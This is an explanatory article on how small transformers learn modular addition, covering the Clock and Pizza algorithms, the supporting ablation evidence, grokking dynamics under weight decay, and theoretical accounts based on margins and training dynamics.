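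One frequency would still put the correct answer first every time, but the loss also depends on how far the correct logit is ahead. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with one frequency, the network would have to multiply its cosine wave by about 10,000. With five equal frequencies, a factor of about 7 is enough. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours using several frequencies.

This argument doesn't explain why the network uses only five of the 56 frequencies, or why it uses these five. Using all 56 would give the correct answer a score of 56 and every other answer a score of −0.5. Nanda and Lieberum listed the number and choice of frequencies among their open questions.

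### Periodic structure throughout the network

If the network uses the Clock algorithm, waves of a few frequencies should dominate its weights. To check this, Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the embedding, treating each of its 128 entries as a list of 113 values. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a substantial amplitude. Five of the six also appeared in later parts of the network, and these are its key frequencies.

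Attention and neuron activations were also periodic. Across all 12,769 pairs, the activation of the first MLP neuron repeated with frequency 42, and the attention of the first head repeated with frequency 35. In the logits, the only large components were products of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same key frequency, such as cos(wa) sin(wb), which are the kind of products found in the addition formulas.

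Nanda and colleagues treat all this only as suggestive, which seems right, since several different algorithms could use the same embedding.

### Reading the sum from the neurons

The weights between the neurons and the logits provide stronger evidence. The network applies two sets of weights here with no nonlinear function between them, so the researchers multiplied the two into a single matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. Each column holds one neuron's effect on the 113 candidate answers.

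The neurons could influence the answers in up to 113 independent patterns, but the Clock algorithm requires only ten, a cosine and a sine over the candidate answers for each of the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from those ten patterns alone, and the error was less than 0.55 percent of the size of the original, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The table therefore has approximately rank 10.

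The table also shows where to look for the sum, because it gives a weighted combination of the 512 neurons that controls each pattern, ten combinations in all. If the algorithm is right, the combination for cos(wc) should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), and the one for sin(wc) should be a multiple of sin(w(a + b)).

The researchers computed all ten combinations on every pair. For the cosine at frequency 41, the largest terms were 44.8 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 44.8 sin(wa) sin(wb), which has exactly the form of the addition identity. The match was slightly less exact at frequency 42, where the coefficients were 64.6 and 68.5 but the identity requires them to be equal. A single term in a + b explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance in each combination.

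This is the most convincing part of the case, in my reading of the evidence's structure, 

because the output weights alone determined which combinations to inspect. The researchers did not search the 512 neurons for a combination that happened to look like cos(w(a + b)).

Nanda and colleagues also tested the final scores directly. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.44 million values. They approximated all of these with the formula for the summed scores, using only five adjustable numbers, one height for each key frequency. The formula explained 95 percent of the variance. Replacing the real logits with the formula's values reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5 percent it didn't explain had slightly increased the loss on the test pairs.

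### Where the products come from

The network still has to multiply waves in a by waves in b. Attention could do this, because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers.

In this network, the equals sign gives itself only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of its attention on average, so each head divides nearly all of its attention between a and b. If A is the share that goes to a, then b gets about 1 − A. Nanda and colleagues found that A ≈ 0.5 + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave with one frequency. This formula explained between 97.9 and 99.1 percent of the variance in each head's attention.

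If v(n) stands for the information that the head copies from a number n, its output is A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b). Substituting the formula for A gives:

½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b))

The second part contains products. In the simple case where g(n) = cos(wn) and v(n) = sin(wn), the terms that mix a and b are −cos(wa) sin(wb) − sin(wa) cos(wb). By the addition identity, these equal −sin(w(a + b)), so the head has computed the sine of the combined angle, apart from the sign and some leftover terms that depend on only one input.

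Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two have attention patterns of frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b by nearly the same amount. They also copy almost the same information, so their products cancel and together they add v(a) + v(b). Nanda and colleagues speculate that this makes up for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small.

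The ReLU neurons must therefore form the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Nanda found this very surprising, since ReLU only turns negative values into zero, but doing so can make the effect of one input depend on the other. For example, a neuron with pre-activation 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb) outputs 2.5 if both cosines are 1, and 0.5 if one is 1 and the other −1. If both are −1, the pre-activation is −1.5, so the output is 0. Raising cos(wb) from −1 to 1 therefore adds 2 to the output when cos(wa) is 1 but only 0.5 when cos(wa) is −1, whereas without the ReLU it would add 2 in both cases.

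Nanda and Lieberum give an approximation for this neuron:

0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

The last term is one of the products the algorithm needs. The approximation is rough. At the three points above, it gives 2.53, 0.28 and −0.25 instead of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

The researchers fitted a more general formula of this kind to every neuron in the trained network. It combines a constant, the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b, all at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6 percent, it explained more than 85 percent of the variance. These neurons also affect the logits almost entirely through waves of their own frequency. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, contribute almost nothing to the logits except cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency. The network thus contains five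 small adding circuits that work in parallel and combine their outputs in the logits.

A single neuron does not hold a clean copy of the sum. In the formula that Nanda and Lieberum fitted to the first neuron, the products are:

36 [cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb)] − 10 cos(wa) cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The bracket equals sin(w(a + b)). The other two terms equal −24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b)), so the neuron also responds to the difference between the inputs, which is useless for addition. Terms in a − b largely cancel when the output weights combine many neurons. It would be hard to tell from this neuron alone that the network adds.

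### Removing and replacing parts

Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to check that the network depends on these quantities, and measured the loss after each change.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
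| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in each neuron's activation | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten predicted directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

The last row shows that the ten directions are necessary. Removing only these directions from the neurons' activity raises the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a random guess. They are also sufficient, since the loss halves when the researchers keep them and discard the rest. Removing a single key frequency from the logits raises the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 does not raise it.

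Removing everything from the logits except the key frequencies cut the network's loss by 70 percent. Nanda and Lieberum think the discarded part was left over from memorisation. They found that the full network did slightly better on its training pairs than on unseen ones, and that this difference vanished when they kept only the waves in a + b. The discarded signals therefore helped on training pairs and hurt on unseen ones.

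When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent and accuracy did not change. The attention heads compute their attention shares with a curved function. When the researchers replaced it with a straight line, as the formula for A implies, the loss fell to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Another ablation shows that a part can matter without computing anything. Besides the output of the attention heads, the MLP receives the embedding of the equals sign directly, bypassing the heads. Removing this input raised the loss to 19.1, far more than removing the ten directions did. But the embedding is identical for every pair, so it can't carry any information about a or b. It presumably supplies a constant that the neurons need to work in the right range.

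### Other training runs

To check that the first network was not an exception, Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies made each network worse than a random guess, with losses between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered the loss to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

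The algorithm is therefore more general than the weights that implement it. Someone who understood the original network could predict the form of the next network's output weights, but knowing that the original used frequency 14 would not help them predict which frequencies the next one uses.

The researchers also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some variation of the algorithm. However, the cosine formula fit some networks much better than others. It explained 95 to 98.5 percent of the variance in the logits for p = 109, 84 to 92 percent for two-layer networks, and only 64 percent for a one-layer network trained on 80 percent of the pairs. The formula doesn't show what accounts for the rest of the variance in that last network.

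A good fit to the logits is also compatible with different computations inside the network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues found another method, the Pizza algorithm, in similar transformers with constant attention.

### What "fully reverse engineer" covered

In their abstract, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". This claim is reasonable if it means that they identified the steps from input to output and confirmed that the network depends on them, but too strong if it means that they explained how every part of the network carries out its step.

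The main gap in this explanation is the ReLU layer. The researchers obtained each neuron's formula by running the network on all pairs and fitting coefficients to the activations. The formula describes the neuron's output but isn't derived from its input weights, so it doesn't explain why those weights, followed by a ReLU, produce these products in these proportions. The approximation for the simple neuron above shows that a ReLU can produce a useful product, but it was also fitted.

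Yip and colleagues argue that the MLP therefore remained a black box, because evaluating a layer on every possible input does not explain how it works internally. They later explained the ReLU step in the related Pizza networks as an approximate integral. Their standard is strict, since Nanda and colleagues did reduce the 12,769 activations of a typical neuron to nine coefficients and showed that the network still works with those coefficients in place of the neuron. But Yip and colleagues are right that a derivation of how the layer multiplies is missing, and this matters because multiplication is the one hard step in the algorithm.

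The explanation also doesn't cover every neuron. The researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas but left the other 79 unchanged because they fell below the 85 percent threshold. The 3 percent rise in loss therefore doesn't measure how well the explanation fits those 79. The test that kept only the waves in a + b applied to every neuron and reduced the loss, so the network doesn't need anything else the 79 neurons do to add correctly.

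One group of neurons has no particular frequency and is always active, so ReLU passes its values on unchanged. Nanda and Lieberum were not entirely sure why this is useful. They also did not know why the embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons do not use.

The analysis also ignores a direct route that carries the attention heads' output to the logits without passing through the MLP neurons. Blocking this route left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues considered the increase significant but too small in absolute terms to matter. Ignoring the route is sensible when explaining which answer the network gives, but the nearly fourfold increase in loss is harder to dismiss when explaining exactly how confident the network is.

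### Nanda's later assessment

Nanda later reviewed the work in a comment on his post with Lieberum. He was proud of it and called it one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, but he thought people often overrate it. He valued it mainly as proof that researchers can recover a nontrivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He found the algorithm itself, and what the work revealed about grokking, much less interesting.

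His main reservation was that the techniques are specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis, and not very useful on real models, though he hoped they might help explain how language models add. He also thought people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model, and that researchers had little left to gain from showing again that they can reverse-engineer small algorithmic networks.

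Nanda's research has since moved further from this kind of work. In December 2025, he announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress on proxy tasks, whether or not its methods explain how a network works internally.

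## How the addition circuit forms during training

The modulo-113 network answered its training pairs correctly thousands of epochs before it could add unseen ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report this kind of delay, and it gave the delay its name. It describes small two-layer transformers trained to complete tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. In the paper's best-known example, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. It got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step one million.

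After a network reaches perfect training accuracy, its weights keep changing because training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident in the correct answers. It isn't obvious why more confidence about the training pairs should lead to correct answers on new ones. In the division run, the loss on unseen pairs even rose until about step 100,000, then began to fall.

### Looking for an unfinished circuit

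Once Nanda and colleagues knew the Clock algorithm and the five key frequencies, they defined two measurements to look for the circuit in earlier versions of the same network.

Restricted loss is the model's loss after the analyst removes everything from the logits except a constant and the key-frequency waves in a + b. It measures how well the circuit would perform alone.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the analyst removes only those waves. It measures how well the network would do without the circuit. The removal should leave memorised answers mostly intact, because they are spread over all 56 frequencies.

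The two measurements divide the training run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

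During the middle phase, training loss and test loss barely change for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss rises. This rise shows that the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on the circuit, while still answering the training pairs correctly.

Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps in the cleanup phase because the network's logits are the sum of the circuit's contribution and the remains of memorisation, which are noise on those pairs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the circuit puts the correct answer 4 points ahead of every other answer, but the noise adds 6 points to one wrong answer, so the network gets the pair wrong by 2 points. If the circuit's lead grows to 5 and the noise shrinks to 3, the network gets the pair right by 2 points. Gradual changes in both parts can therefore produce a sudden change in accuracy.

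To find out when the circuit forms, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's accuracy at different points in training, keeping only the key frequencies. This reduced network generalised before the full network did, so the circuit was already working while noise from the other frequencies obscured its effect.

### Weight decay and the amount of data

Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay causes the network to switch from memorisation to the addition circuit. A network that memorises needs more weight for every additional training pair, while the circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the circuit reaches a given training loss with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, as expected if this explanation is correct.

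This explanation also fits the results of training on different fractions of the pairs. With 10 or 20 percent of the pairs, the network did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 percent it generalised after a delay, and with 60 percent or more it generalised without one. At p = 53, where there are far fewer pairs to memorise, the original weight decay was too weak to make the network generalise, but it did generalise when weight decay was five times as strong.

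Without weight decay, the modulo-113 network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. The stronger the weight decay, the earlier the jump came. Barez and colleagues cite further support from Varma and colleagues, who used the idea of two competing circuits to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

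But weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because the division run that made grokking famous used none. Nanda and colleagues suggest that sudden instabilities, which occur with some training procedures, had a similar effect in that run. However, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked without any such instability. Its weights began to grow when generalisation set in. Smaller weights can therefore lead to grokking, but they aren't required for it.

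Networks can also learn to add without the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in algorithmic tasks.

### Why the measurements do not predict the jump

Restricted and excluded loss are of limited use for forecasting because the analyst needs the key frequencies to compute them, and reads those from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that works without the key frequencies. They computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately, took the highest, and got broadly similar curves. This version still depends on knowing that the network will use waves.

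Gromov tracked how concentrated each neuron's weights were on a few frequencies. He scaled the Fourier coefficients so that their squares added up to 1, then summed their fourth powers. The result is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and close to 0 if many coefficients are equal in size. In his networks, this number rose from the start of training and rose faster around the jump.

None of these measures has a threshold that predicts when the jump will happen. In all five of the main runs by Nanda and colleagues, memorisation ended at around 1,400 epochs, but the timing of the later phases varied between runs. They say they lack a theory that would predict this timing.

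### A solution written down by hand

Measurements during training also don't explain why the network learns waves. Gromov took a first step toward an explanation by writing down weights that solve modular addition. His network has two layers and uses a squaring function instead of ReLU. He trained it with mean squared error, the average squared distance from the target outputs.

Each neuron has one frequency and receives cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t), where s and t are offsets that shift the two waves. Squaring this sum gives:

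1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2s) + ½ cos(2wb + 2t) + cos(w(a + b) + s + t) + cos(w(a − b) + s − t)

The fourth term contains the sum a + b, so the squaring function performs the multiplication used in the Clock algorithm. The neuron contributes to each candidate answer c through an output weight cos(wc + u). If u = s + t, the offsets cancel in one part of the result, leaving ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

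All the other parts keep an offset. If the network has many neurons with random values of s and t, those parts point in different directions and nearly cancel, while the useful part adds up. The solution is approximate at any finite width and improves as the network gets wider. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes it as holding in the limit of infinite width.

Gromov's trained networks came close to this solution. Their weights were periodic, and u was approximately s + t. They also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the handwritten version, because training can tune the offsets rather than rely on chance for the cancellation. The construction extends to other tasks. For example, replacing a and b with their squares inside the cosines makes the network compute a² + b², and training found that solution as well.

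### Why waves beat a lookup table

A handwritten solution shows that waves can solve modular addition, but other methods can too. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a lookup table that fits into the same kind of network. It uses two neurons for each pair (a, b), whose outputs add up to 1 for that pair and cancel for every other. The table gives the right answer for every pair without concentrating on particular frequencies, though it needs 25,538 neurons at p = 113.

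Morwani and colleagues explained why training tends to produce waves by using the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer on the input pair where that lead is smallest. Larger weights increase any network's margin, so the comparison between networks holds the total size of the weights fixed. They proved that in every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, with offsets that satisfy Gromov's condition, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

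Neurons settle on single frequencies because a neuron contributes more to the margin when it uses one frequency than when it splits its weights between two. At each frequency, its average contribution depends on the product of three amplitudes, those of the waves in its weights for a, for b and for the answer. If all three amplitudes are 1 at one frequency, the product is 1. If the neuron divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each amplitude drops to about 0.71 and each product to about 0.35, for a total of about 0.71.

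At p = 113, the best wave network has a margin about 7.6 times as large as the lookup table's, even with the table's weights scaled as favourably as possible.

The theorem assumes one hidden layer with a squaring function, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and training on all pairs. For p = 113 the minimum is 448 neurons, so the wave solution does not need infinite width if the offsets are well chosen. An earlier theorem connects this result to training with cross-entropy, the loss used for the modulo-113 network. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the weights that minimise the total loss approaches the largest possible margin. But gradient descent might not find those weights. The penalty in the theorem also differs from ordinary weight decay because it cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights.

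Morwani and colleagues trained networks at p = 71. With the squaring function and the special penalty, nearly every neuron had exactly one frequency. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, about 90 percent of the strength of a typical neuron's input weights was at one frequency. Both networks used all the frequencies. The modulo-113 transformer used only five of 56, so the theorem's result that each neuron has one frequency carries over to it approximately, but the result that the network uses every frequency does not.

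### How a neuron gets its frequency

Nanda and colleagues (2023) guessed that the random starting weights might already contain pieces of the circuit, and that training could strengthen the useful ones. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out such a process for two-layer networks, assuming small starting weights, cross-entropy loss and training on all pairs. Their proofs use squaring as the activation function, while their main experiments use 512 ReLU neurons at p = 23.

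A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. In this network both inputs share the same weights, so Gromov's condition becomes u = 2s, and each frequency in each neuron has a misalignment d = 2s − u. While the weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect one another. If A is the height of the input wave and B the height of the output wave, they grow at approximately these rates:

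growth of A = 2pAB cos(d)

growth of B = pA² cos(d)

Meanwhile d moves towards zero. A frequency that starts with a misalignment of 10 degrees grows almost three times as fast at first as one of the same height that starts at 70 degrees, because the cosines of these angles are 0.98 and 0.34. The lead then compounds, since larger waves both grow and align faster. He et al. call this a lottery and proved that if all frequencies start at equal height, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron.

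They also connect this process to the margin. While the weights are small, lowering the cross-entropy loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin over all wrong answers. Gradient descent therefore starts in the direction that the theorem of Morwani and colleagues would suggest, although the theorem concerns the smallest margin rather than the average.

One of their experiments suggests that relying on the squaring function is a less serious limitation than it looks. They trained a network with ReLU and then swapped in other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the squaring function or the absolute value, and fell to about 4 percent with a cube or no nonlinearity. ReLU equals half the input plus half its absolute value. The input terms cancel across the neurons, leaving the absolute value terms, which behave much like a square.

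When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, they saw grokking, but the stages differed from those in the table above. Waves began to form during memorisation, mixed with noise at other frequencies. The test loss then dropped sharply while the weights were still growing, and the weights shrank only in a slow final stage. The modulo-113 transformer, by contrast, didn't use the key frequencies during memorisation, and its weights were already shrinking before test performance jumped. In both accounts, weight decay removes what the circuit doesn't need, but the order of events evidently depends on the network and the training set-up.

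### What a theory of training adds

Analysing a finished network alone can't show whether the waves in its weights were likely or a fluke. The margin theorem gives a reason to expect them before training begins, and the lottery predicts from a neuron's starting weights which frequency will come to dominate it. This makes the circuit interpretation more credible, because two independent lines of work, one starting from trained weights and the other from the training objective, lead to the same structure.

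Theory is less informative about when the circuit will appear. The efficiency argument identifies conditions that favour it, such as more data and suitable weight decay, but doesn't predict the epoch at which it forms. He et al. bound the time one frequency takes to dominate a neuron, and this bound shrinks with a larger modulus or larger starting weights. But it assumes training on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs on which accuracy could jump. None of these proofs covers a transformer, and Nanda and Lieberum's question of why their transformer learned those five frequencies remains open.

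Some evidence suggests that waves appear well outside the settings of the proofs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum.

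When each letter had one fixed picture, the model grokked, and its attention layer concentrated on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The MLP's pre-activations already contained products of waves in a and b, so attention had done the multiplication that ReLU neurons largely performed in the modulo-113 network. Kim and colleagues found directions in these pre-activations that closely matched the formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

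The same periodic structure appears in a network with a very different output, though the model is still a one-layer transformer inside. The evidence for the final step is somewhat weaker than in the original case. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from the output weights, but an image generator has no separate weights for each answer, so Kim and colleagues estimated the directions from activations while showing the model the correct picture. They leave open how far the mechanism extends beyond modular addition.

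## Clock or Pizza: rival explanations of the same task

Nanda and colleagues found some variation of the Clock algorithm in every network that generalised when trained with weight decay. In the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a small change to the transformer leads it to learn a different method. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are.

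Constant attention can only add information about a to information about b, whereas two of the heads in the modulo-113 network multiplied them. Networks of both kinds still learned to answer all the unseen pairs correctly, so no one could tell from their accuracy that they worked differently.

### Averaging two points on a circle

Both kinds of network place each number n at the point (cos(wn), sin(wn)). The Clock algorithm adds the two inputs' angles, so its result stays on the circle. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, so its result usually lies inside the circle. Two standard identities give the midpoint:

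½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, or in the opposite direction if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

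To score the answers, the network needs the full angle w(a + b) instead of half of it. Doubling the angle also merges the two opposite directions, because twice 180 degrees is a full turn. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then:

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

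(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b))

ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), although trained networks use a more complicated combination of many neurons. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer c, as in the Clock algorithm:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It multiplies every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it brings the scores closer together when a and b are far apart on the circle.

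### Two pairs with the same answer

With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (5, 4) and (6, 3) both sum to 9, so the correct answer for each is 2. The numbers 5 and 4 are neighbours on the circle, and their midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at a distance of 0.90 from the centre. The numbers 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, and their midpoint is (−0.14, −0.17), only 0.22 from the centre. Both midpoints lie at about 231.4 degrees. Doubling this angle and subtracting a full turn gives about 103 degrees, which is the position of 2.

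The correct answer's logit is therefore 0.90 for (5, 4) and 0.22 for (6, 3). For each pair, the highest wrong logit is 62 percent of the correct one, so the correct answer leads by 0.34 for (5, 4) but by only 0.08 for (6, 3). The Clock algorithm would give both pairs a correct logit of 1 and a lead of 0.38.

At k = 2, the numbers 6 and 3 become neighbours and their correct logit rises to 0.90. The table shows the correct logits for four pairs whose answer is 2.

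| Pair | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| (5, 4) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| (6, 3) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

Using several frequencies makes up for the weakness of each one. An analyst who looks only at the final logits can miss that weakness, because every pair of different numbers has the same total here.

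The weakness is worst for inputs exactly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle. The sums differ (8 and 10), but later layers cannot distinguish the pairs from the midpoint alone. With an odd modulus, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness when they kept only one circle of the embedding at a time. With a single circle, their constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent of pairs right. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b, and three circles gave 100 percent accuracy.

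The constant-attention network also had three companion circles, one for each main circle, with all the angles doubled. Inputs half a turn apart on a main circle land on the same point of its companion, which therefore works best for the pairs that the main circle handles worst. The finished network hardly used the companions, and removing them lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them.

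### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the algorithms into two measures, so that a program could classify many networks.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a network's output responds to small changes in the embeddings of its two inputs, a and b. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. A network that begins by adding the embeddings should score close to 1, because the same change to either embedding has the same effect on the sum. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the two gradients usually differ.

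Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logit depends on a − b. The analyst groups all input pairs by their difference, finds the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, averages these over all groups, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference almost determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts, while a value near 1 means the logit depends little on the difference.

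| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

These results identify the constant-attention network as the Pizza and the other as the Clock. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but its measurements all fit this assignment.)

Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas with all 205,379 logits of the constant-attention network, again one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

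The second figure doesn't mean that the network is three-quarters Clock, because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)) and each explains much of the other's variance. The Pizza formula's extra factor, a |cos|, averages 2/π over a full turn, and its square averages ½. If a network's logits follow the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula therefore still explains (2/π)² ÷ ½, or about 81 percent, of their variance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) got the same 81 percent from artificial logits, whichever formula generated them, and they warn that explained variance alone can't distinguish the two algorithms.

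We can compare this 81 percent with results from the modulo-113 network, where the Clock formula explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. A single wave in a + b also explained at least 93 percent of the variance in each of the neuron combinations that feed the logits. Neither figure could be much above 81 percent in a pure Pizza network, so the modulo-113 network is closer to the Clock in its output, although nobody had the Pizza formula in mind when testing it.

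### How attention strength changes the result

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. They called the share of learned attention the attention rate, which runs from 0 (fully constant) to 1 (ordinary attention). As the rate rose, the learned algorithm changed rather sharply from Pizza to Clock.

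Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they switched. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width helps the MLP more than attention, because a head's attention to a position is a single number at any width. Some networks near the boundary may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

A network with ordinary, fully learned attention does not always learn a Clock. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports one that is a Pizza by both measures, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. It was obtained after several tries at a width of 1,024, eight times the usual width. The paper also follows a network with ordinary attention through training, in which a pizza-like pattern forms early and then gradually disappears.

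Zhong and colleagues limited their main comparison of Clock and Pizza to the minority of trained networks whose embeddings formed almost perfect circles. These made up 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In other networks, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional looping curves. Such a curve can arise when each coordinate is a wave of a different frequency, so these networks may still use waves. Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study.

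### A template that covers both

These results seemed to be evidence against the universality hypothesis. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks nevertheless share a more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, any number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

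This method does not work for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. In the modulo-113 network, a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers (113/14). It has nearly the same value at 0, 8, 16 and 105, so these numbers form an approximate coset, much like a set of numbers that share a remainder modulo 8.

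McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets for a prime modulus p using a step size d for which d × k leaves remainder 1 modulo p, where k is the frequency. An approximate coset around c is the run of numbers from c − k₁d to c + k₂d in steps of d, where k₁ and k₂ set its length. For p = 113 and frequency 14, d is 105, so each step is equivalent to subtracting 8.

For each frequency, the network gives high scores to the numbers in an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, and the summed score is highest for the one number that all these sets share. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The Clock and the Pizza are two ways to compute the scores for one frequency, and both are consistent with this account.

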